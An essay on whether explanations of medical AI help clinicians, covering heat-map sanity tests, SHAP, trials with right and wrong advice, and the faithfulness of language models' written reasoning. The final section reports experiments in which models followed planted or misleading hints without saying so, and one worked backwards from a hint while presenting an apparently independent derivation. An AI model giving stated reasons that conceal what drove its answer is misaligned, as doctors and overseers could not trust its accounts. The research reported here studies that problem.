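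Heat maps are not always reliable for audits, and they can be useful for single patients. Random errors in the maps would tend to cancel out over hundreds of images, but an error that the method makes on every image would mislead the auditor. With a single patient, a radiologist can use a heat map to decide where to look, then judge the marked area herself. For this, the map needs to mark the disease, but it doesn't need to match what the network computed.

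### "Ersatz understanding"

Babic and colleagues make a broader case against requiring post hoc explanations. Developers fit the explaining algorithm to the black box's predictions, not the original data, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the output. The user gets what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. They argue that the explaining algorithm cannot copy the black box perfectly, because the two would then be identical.

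That last step is weaker than it seems, because an imperfect copy may be accurate enough near a particular patient. Ribeiro and colleagues propose a measure of fit that can be used to check this. The two alarms also show a problem that the word "ersatz" doesn't quite describe. SHAP's scores there summarize the alarm's own outputs exactly, but the doctor still doesn't understand the alarm because the same scores fit two different rules.

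Babic and colleagues also object that explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to justify the difference. They also doubt that such explanations help anyone find out who or what was responsible for a mistake, because the explanation only approximates the calculation that went wrong, and a modern system may contain several black boxes, each needing its own partial explanation. Suppose the strict alarm does not sound for a patient with fever alone, who then dies of sepsis. Investigators who had only the 0.5 and 0.5 from earlier patients could not tell whether the alarm had malfunctioned or worked as designed. They would learn more by rerunning a stored copy of the model on the stored inputs.

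Their conclusion applies only to regulation and routine care, so researchers may still use post hoc methods to generate hypotheses and then test them. Babic and colleagues also expect plausible explanations to make doctors overconfident, but only experiments with doctors can show whether this happens.

### Tests of heat maps

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using ordinary photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. They compared the heat maps from both tests with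 those of the properly trained network.

When the researchers randomised the network's weights, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced practically the same maps as before, and these resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained network. With some other methods, the randomised network's map still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, even though its scores no longer correlated with the original ones. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the difference.

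*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. The 2018 result therefore doesn't settle whether a particular method works. Adebayo and colleagues still showed that a ​map's convincing appearance is very weak evidence that it describes what the model did, and passing their tests rules out only gross failure.

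In 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, Grad-CAM was the best of the seven at outlining abnormalities. But on average, its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines 24% less than three radiologists' outlines did, and the gap was widest for small abnormalities. This gap matters if a hospital wants to use the maps to locate abnormalities. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* notes that some clinics were already using the maps for quality assurance.

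The benchmark measured whether the maps marked the disease, not whether they were faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) separated these two questions in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients with one of three kinds of tumour. They trained one network normally and another with a technique that encourages Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent across flipped or cropped versions of an image.

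| | Normal training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tumour type | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest point lies inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of all heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The insertion and deletion scores measure faithfulness. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the areas the map highlights most first, so the network's confidence should recover quickly if the map is faithful. Deletion removes those areas first, so confidence should fall quickly. The second network's maps matched the tumours better, but one of these scores improved, the other got worse, and a third faithfulness score did not change.

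For pituitary tumours, the normally trained network was right about 95% of the time, but the hottest point on the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour in only 7% of cases. Earlier research had found that programs can identify the tumour type in this data set from parts of the image outside the tumour, because different tumours tend to appear in different slices of the brain. A map that misses the tumour might therefore correctly show that the network used a shortcut, and a map that reassures a radiologist might fail to show this.

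Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the deletion test can mislead. They tested seven heat map methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed parts of each scan in order of heat, starting with the hottest, and calculated the network's average confidence as they did so. In one version they painted the removed parts black, and in another they blocked those parts inside the network to keep them out of the calculation. If a map is faithful, average confidence should be well below what it is when parts are removed in random order.

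| Order of removal | Parts blocked | Parts painted black |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.355 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.358 |

When the researchers blocked the parts, all three methods in the table clearly beat the random order. When they painted the parts black, the advantage almost disappeared. Poolpol and colleagues think this is because black patches make the scan unlike anything the network was built for, so its confidence drops whichever parts are painted first. They consider blocking the better test, and on that test heat maps carry information about what the network uses. This is only modest support for heat maps, because the network classified just 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. Most of the methods also highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their faithfulness scores differed substantially,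 so a radiologist could not have identified the more faithful ones by eye.

The stability of a heat map also depends on the method used to make it. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, all with a final AUC above 0.99. They compared each network's heat maps partway through training with those near the end, on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. An overlap of 1 means the two maps marked the same area. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's overlap was higher than InceptionV3's, at 0.69 against 0.64.

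Some of the change may be real, since the additional training altered the networks and improved their accuracy. But both methods were applied to the same networks, so the reversal must come from the methods. A hospital that installs an update might see the same diagnosis with a different red patch and be unable to tell whether the basis for the diagnosis had changed. Elangovan and Ting also cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

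Researchers at the FDA found that heat maps can be unstable even when the model doesn't change. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. When they varied the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the heat maps changed noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. One of the rotations was 50 degrees, which is a large change, but doses do vary between clinics. Lago and colleagues propose that manufacturers report separately whether an explanation is consistent, plausible to experts, faithful to the model and useful for the task. The results from brain and breast MRI support this separation.

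### Glucose is not a pixel

Cinà and colleagues concede that a highlighted area containing a kidney doesn't prove the network recognised the kidney, but argue that this objection applies mainly to images, because a pixel, unlike an entry in a health record, means nothing by itself. If an explanation singles out a patient's blood glucose and body mass index, a doctor may be able to judge whether the output is sensible. She may also notice that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying, and so distrust the output.

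This is a good answer to the complaint that explanations show where a model looked but not what it found there. Fever and lactate have clear meanings, and a doctor who sees that lactate contributed to the alarm can check how the laboratory handled the sample. A risk figure alone would give her no reason to check. But the two alarms have equally clear inputs and identical scores, so knowing what the inputs mean does not tell her how the model combined them. She still needs to rerun the model without the lactate to learn whether the alarm would go off.

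A low score can also mislead a doctor into thinking the model treated a result as harmless. Suppose a third alarm sounds if a patient has any one of five signs, including high lactate, and the patient has all five. The Shapley rule gives each sign a score of 0.2. The doctor might conclude that the lactate hardly mattered, although it would have triggered the alarm by itself. Health records contain many overlapping signs like these, because a sick patient often has a fast pulse, a fever and abnormal blood tests at once.

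There is little evidence yet on how explanations of health-record models perform in practice. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that only 16 reported any explanation method or interpretable model. Most studies that provided explanations had not tested whether these were clinically meaningful, stable or useful.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that every technology can fail, and that a tool can still be useful if people know how it fails and how to counter those failures. Scientists often misuse p-values, for instance, but that is a poor reason to abandon significance testing. They point out that keeping unrealistic patients out of the calculation can counter one known attack on SHAP. Other researchers are working on ways to report how uncertain an explanation is.

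This defence is convincing where someone can detect the failure. Developers can run randomisation and deletion tests before releasing a product, and discard a heat map method that behaves like an edge detector. A doctor looking at one patient's heat map cannot run those tests. She can check a doubtful thermometer against another, but if a second heat map disagrees with the first, she cannot tell which is right.

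The two alarms are an even harder case for this defence, because SHAP divides the credit there exactly as Shapley's rule prescribes, so there is no malfunction to detect or repair. Training could teach doctors that a score of 0.5 does not predict what would happen without that sign, and software could let them change an input and see the result. Cinà and colleagues themselves advise using a simple, inherently interpretable model whenever possible. For the ward's alarm, the screen would display the rule itself, "fever and high lactate", and the doctor could see at once that a spoiled lactate sample leaves the flag without a basis.

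## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

An explanation that describes a model imperfectly could still be useful if clinicians who see it follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong advice and showing explanations to only some of them.

Suppose a model advises doctors on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them. (The figures are invented.)

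| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

With explanations, the doctors follow the model 90 times instead of 68, and a survey would probably find that they trust it more. They also make 74 correct decisions instead of 64, because most of the advice is right. But their overreliance, the rate at which they follow wrong advice, rises from 60% to 90%, so they now follow wrong and correct advice at the same rate. If a distribution shift left the model right only half the time, doctors with the same habits would make 50 correct decisions with explanations and 55 without. A useful explanation would lead doctors to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often.

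An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had a similar result on a smaller scale. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper counts its overall result as support for the hypothesis that explanations improve reliance, but warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

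Asking clinicians whether they trust a system cannot replace testing whether they reject its wrong advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave explanations. The extra trust is beneficial only if the system deserves it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* distinguishes perceived trust from justified trust and warns that a persuasive heat map can hide a model's failures.

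### Trials with right and wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested advice from a deliberately biased model on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray for each patient. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

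Two vignettes came without AI. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see image-based explanations as well. Adding the reported changes to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%, gives these figures:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
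| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate, and the explanations did little to prevent it. Explanations appeared to improve accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than without AI. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, the researchers concluded that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the biased models.

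This is good evidence against relying on such explanations as a safety check. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations in both rows, though, so this is not evidence that they made matters worse.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs each, with help from a model that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the model's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation: a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model.

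Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by more than 20 percentage points. Showing the AI's diagnosis without an explanation raised it most, by about 26 points, although the differences between formats could be due to chance. Only the heat maps and the written reasons made the physicians significantly more confident, and neither made them more accurate than the diagnosis alone did.

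When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever format they saw. But they were right only about one time in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who gave up her own wrong diagnosis for the model's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but her score would still be zero. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence of resilience, which is how Xu and colleagues interpret it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, similarly calls expertise a "firewall".

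A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice, because the students relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong. But even in this comparison, Xu and colleagues classed people as "deferential" if they were never right when the model was wrong, a definition that a poor diagnostician could fit without being influenced by the model.

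The researchers also asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Without AI, they were right 69.7% of the time, which was high enough for wrong advice to lower their accuracy noticeably. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the lay people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
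| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |

Written reasons from a language model moved both figures further. The formats that helped people more when the model was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply make people more likely to agree. But the differences between these three rows are small, and lay people lack the knowledge a doctor could use to question an explanation.

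### When explanations have helped

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when AI predictions came with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

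Several things could account for the better result. The dermatologists were specialists working in their own field, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's trial were hospital generalists. The explanations resembled those that dermatologists give each other, and a dermatologist could check them against the picture of the lesion. The studies differ in all these ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

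We also can't conclude from the 2.8-point gain in average accuracy that the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice, since the doctors in the invented example gained ten points while rejecting less of it.

The form of the explanation may well matter. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Feature attributions such as heat maps mostly improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies linked better results on objective measures, as well as better opinions, to explanations that show similar past cases or name a concept clinicians recognise, such as an irregular border.

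The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile". In the trial by Xu and colleagues, physicians were no more accurate with similar images than with the diagnosis alone. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more among lay people who saw similar images than among those who did not.

More plausibly, an explanation helps only if it contains a claim the doctor can check. If a high temperature triggered a sepsis flag, for example, she can retake it and get evidence about the patient that does not come from the model. That would explain why dermatologists with a lesion in front of them benefited, but it remains a conjecture until someone compares checkable and uncheckable explanations in the same trial.

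Wrong explanations may most easily mislead the people who most need help. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which explanations supported less experienced staff and helped clinicians make sense of ambiguous cases, but risked confirmation bias and overreliance. In the melanoma task, the lay people whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential had been right 65.8% of the time without AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest.

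### What a vignette leaves out

The clinicians in Jabbour's vignette study could read the examination findings but could not listen to the patient's chest again, and the physicians who diagnosed skin diseases had only a photograph, without a history or an examination. If explanations help mainly by prompting doctors to check something, these experiments may underestimate their value, because they removed most of what a doctor could check.

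These studies may also overestimate how well clinicians reject wrong advice. Participants know that the researchers will check their answers, and they have no pager or queue of other patients to distract them. On a busy ward, a doctor might glance at a heat map and move on.

The researchers also set the error rates themselves. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's trial came from a biased model, and each layperson who looked for melanoma saw two wrong predictions in 12. A doctor who uses a model for a year might see errors so rarely that she stops looking for them. Or she might learn its typical errors, such as false alarms after hip operations. An experiment with nine vignettes or 12 photographs can't show which is more likely.

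For these reasons, the effect sizes in these studies are unreliable estimates of how often doctors follow wrong advice in practice. The comparison between groups with and without explanations is more reliable because both groups worked under the same artificial conditions.

The reason for a study's result is often unclear. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their decisions about the advice and their attitudes together. Without all three measures, a study may show that accuracy fell but not whether clinicians trusted the system too much or found it confusing.

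### How false assurance arises

A plausible explanation can make a doctor more confident in what she already believes. Suppose she suspects pneumonia when she first sees an X-ray, the model reports pneumonia, and its heat map covers the area she was worried about. The map comes from the same model as the prediction, so it is not independent evidence, though she may treat it as such. The model may also have responded to something else in that area. She may then stop looking for signs of heart failure that would have changed her mind.

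Doctors may also take the absence of anything odd as a sign of safety. This is partly reasonable, since a strange explanation can reveal a fault, but many faults leave the explanation looking normal. Suppose that a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. Its explanation looks odd in 3 of those 10 cases, and also in 9 of the 90 cases in which it is right. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Explanation looks odd | Explanation looks normal |
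|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 3 | 7 |
| Model right | 9 | 81 |

Among the 88 cases with a normal-looking explanation, the model is wrong in 7, or 8%. The chance of error was 10% before the doctor saw the explanation, so she learns almost nothing from a normal-looking one. She learns more from an odd-looking explanation, because a quarter of the predictions with one are wrong, but she would still be mistaken to reject them all.

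When an explanation looks strange, a doctor may conclude that the model has detected something she missed. Sometimes she is right. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, for example, was strange but real. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, describe how people come to treat a system as an epistemic authority, a source whose judgement they expect to be better than their own. On one strict philosophical account, such an authority's judgement replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Decades of headlines about AI beating doctors encourage people to treat AI as this kind of authority.

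A doctor who is reassured by normal explanations, and who takes strange ones as evidence that the model detects patterns she can't, will accept the model's advice either way. The explanation then cannot help her reject a mistake, although she may sincerely feel that she has checked the advice.

Lack and colleagues also cite research in which adding an explanation increased trust even when its content was random and unrelated to the output. Their own argument, about language models, is theoretical, and they say that apparent reasoning does not necessarily make people defer. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in the mental health study, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, and had no effect or reduced it when they were confusing. Clarity depends largely on how the designers present an explanation,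 so a wrong prediction can come with a very clear one.

Expertise can interrupt this process. The dermatology trial's lead author told Columbia DBMI that an expert can judge an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". But an expert in one field can be a novice in another, so a surgeon who can spot a poor explanation for a wound infection alert may not spot one when the alert concerns a rare heart rhythm.

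### Advice without reasons

Clinicians also misuse advice that comes without explanations, so leaving explanations out because they might falsely reassure doctors would not fully solve the problem. In Jabbour's trial, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points among clinicians who saw no explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described overreliance or related biases. It also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and some whose trust collapsed after they saw the system make errors, even though its performance was within the expected range. Two studies found that reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into daily work.

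*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what doctors do with a recommendation that comes without an explanation. The paper's system recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original clinicians' treatment choices, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

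The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex vignettes, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Following the system's recommendation every time would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, and those without AI did so in 47.1%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance, but the physicians clearly did much better than the system.

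Physicians chose the exact treatment that the system recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% of unaided decisions, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. Although this looks like overreliance, many physicians who received poor advice chose a neighbouring treatment, such as slightly less fluid, and these adjusted plans were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. Several physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

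Doctors can sometimes correct poor advice without knowing the reasons for it, if they know enough about the patient and the treatment to work out an alternative. This partly supports the view that validated accuracy is enough, although neither the system's score nor the doctors' agreement with it would have predicted the result.

### Training and better design

Defenders of explanations can object that these experiments tested poor explanations on people who had not learned to use them. The objection is fair for the heat maps in particular. Training could teach doctors that a heat map is not a second opinion and that a normal-looking explanation barely lowers the chance of error, but it could not help them recognise the seven wrong predictions in the example above whose explanations look normal, because those explanations contain no sign of the error.

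Feedback might teach doctors to recognize wrong advice better than a course would. Lack and colleagues compare AI advice to the finishing time on a washing machine's display, which people soon learn to distrust if the machine keeps running late. Doctors seldom get such clear feedback, because early treatment can prevent the sepsis that a system predicted and make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Hospitals could tell doctors how patients fared after a doctor followed or overrode the system, but for many conditions it would still be unclear whether the advice was right.

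Another proposal is to hide the AI's advice until the doctor has recorded her own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend this because more people deferred to the model when they saw its advice first. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But the order made no difference to final accuracy once everyone had seen the same information.

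Doctors who form their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice may be harder to mislead, but other research suggests they may also benefit less from good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy, while suggestions made after doctors had formed a hypothesis had little effect. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

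Designers might also try to make advice less directive, so that doctors have to think for themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues tested two alternatives to a single recommendation: a list of two or three treatments to consider, and a list of treatments to avoid. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with the single recommendation, 47.9% with the list of treatments to consider, and 42.9% with the list of treatments to avoid. The list of treatments to avoid did significantly worse than the single recommendation. When it wrongly included good treatments, physicians avoided them. Some physicians found it frustrating to receive conflicting options with similar confidence, and the researchers think both lists drew attention away from the patient.

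An explanation design can sound sensible and still fail, and only testing it with clinicians will show this. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people took 140% more time to answer questions with one elaborate visual explanation than with ordinary heat maps. Adding interactive arrows that pointed out similar images cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. This is encouraging, but any extra reading time could still be too much on a ward with frequent false alarms.

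## Does a language model's written reasoning count as an explanation?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can give reasons for its answers in plain English. Suppose the surgical ward replaces its sepsis alarm with an assistant built on such a model. The assistant reads a patient's notes and writes that sepsis is likely because her heart rate has risen for six hours and her lactate has doubled since the morning. Her doctor needs no special training to follow this. MYCIN also gave reasons in English, but it displayed rules it had applied. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes all its text, by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons match what led to the answer.

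Many researchers still treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the central claims depended on the written reasoning being a true account.

### Reasoning, summary and justification

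A chain of thought is text that a model generates before its answer. Each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can shape the answer, much as working on paper helps a person do long division. A heat map cannot shape the answer, because separate software draws it afterwards. How much the text matters may depend on how hard the problem is. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) distinguishes difficult diagnoses, which a model may be unable to make without written steps, from easy tasks such as spotting an obvious abnormality on an X-ray. For an easy task, a model may write steps only because it learned to do so in training.

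Doctors may never see the chain of thought. Lack and colleagues point out that products often hide it, have a smaller model summarise it, or display only a status label such as "analysing". A summary can omit an important step in the chain of thought.

A justification requested after a model answers is even further from the cause of the answer. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, an image-recognition network made each diagnosis before GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote reasons for it, so those reasons could not have influenced the diagnosis. *EarlyDx* (2026), a collection of emergency department cases for testing models, similarly includes rationales that a language model wrote to support the reference diagnoses it was given.

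### What planted hints reveal

Researchers often test written reasoning by adding a hint. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with an added line such as "the correct answer is option B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the answer should mention the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave language models general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but researchers who traced its internal calculations found that it had worked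 backwards from the hint.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. These rates are rough, since Young found in earlier work that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

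Tests on medical questions show a similar gap. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hint pointing to a wrong option led the models to choose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

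In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they then checked whether the visible response mentioned the misleading sentence.

| | Chose the wrong option after invented evidence / bare assertion | Response mentioned the evidence / assertion |
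|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% / 73% | 90% / 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% / 62% | 46% / 7% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 21% / 49% | 48% / 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the invented evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the assertion, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention the invented evidence. So when a response didn't mention the evidence, the model usually hadn't followed it. The two open models' chains of thought mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. GPT-5.4's provider, like other leading companies, withholds the full chain of thought.

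A mistaken diagnosis in a hospital record can have the same effect as a deliberately planted hint if staff copy it from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. A hint's effect also depends on its apparent source. A bare assertion raised how often GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option by 71 points when it seemed to come from an authority, but by only 4 when it seemed to come from the patient.

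A chain of thought that omits a hint may still be partly accurate, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can even be faithful. Similarly, a doctor who overhears a colleague say "sepsis" might check the chart again, find real signs of it, and report only the signs. Her account omits the colleague's remark, but the signs she reports did persuade her.

Linzmayer and Elhadad tested how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. They took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had reached the planted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each one off at various points, placed the first part under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the hint was invented evidence, the model typically needed 35% of the original text to reach the planted answer half the time. When the hint was a bare assertion,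 it needed 72% of the text. So the text carries some of the influence, but after a bare assertion most of the reasoning may have little to do with the conclusion. They did not run the same test on reasoning produced without a hint, so the late shift toward the planted answer may partly reflect how models normally settle on an answer.

### Changing the evidence

Another way to test written reasons is to change the facts they mention. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the part of the question that supported each step, then blanked out one quoted part at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, a figure the researchers call a lower bound. Clues in medical questions often overlap, so a model may have used a fact even if deleting it didn't change the answer. For example, if a question mentions chest pain, sweating and an abnormal heart tracing, any two may be enough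 to suggest a heart attack.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered clinical details instead of deleting them. In a question about a drug to prevent acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", but the model Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across 11 fairly small models with readable reasoning, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning in any way that reflected the new detail.

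Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, because two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed. Some of the edits may also have been too minor to mention. The mountain sickness example is harder to excuse, because the written reasoning described a different question from the one asked.

A high exam score does not make a model's stated reasons more trustworthy. On 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that the reasons for correct answers were often less faithful than those for wrong ones. A model may have learned some textbook answers so thoroughly that no single clue in the question affects them. Expert graders cannot solve this by reading more carefully. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what a model wrote,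 but that it takes an experiment to determine whether the written reasoning caused the answer.

### Reasons a doctor can check

The doctor on the ward may not need to know what caused the assistant's answer. She can look up both lactate results to check the assistant's claim that the patient's level has doubled since the morning. A doubling is a reason to worry about sepsis even if the model reached its answer in some other way, and if the claim is false, she has found a mistake. *EarlyDx* takes this approach by tying each diagnosis to a particular laboratory value, scan finding or vital sign.

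*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that separates the evidence for a prediction from its cause more sharply. One model predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A language model then looks up relevant passages in a medical reference work, makes its own prediction and explains it. The doctor sees this explanation only if the two predictions match, which happened in 82% of test cases. The explanation would be misleading as an account of how the first model reached its prediction, but it could still be useful as a referenced argument about the patient. In these preliminary experiments, the first model was right 75% of the time and the language model 71%.

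Checkable evidence is often enough for deciding what to do next for one patient, but it can be selective. The assistant might correctly report the lactate and heart rate but omit a normal temperature, a falling white cell count and a long delay in processing the lactate sample. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V misdiagnosed a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so people could compare this claim with the photograph and still be misled.

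Such evidence is also a poor substitute for knowing what caused a system's recommendations when hospitals audit it. Massachusetts General Hospital warns that an assistant could give a clinically appropriate reason for every recommendation while its recommendations as a whole varied with patients' insurance status or postcode. Checking each patient's reasons would not reveal this, but an auditor could find it by comparing recommendations across patients, or by changing the postcode and rerunning the model.

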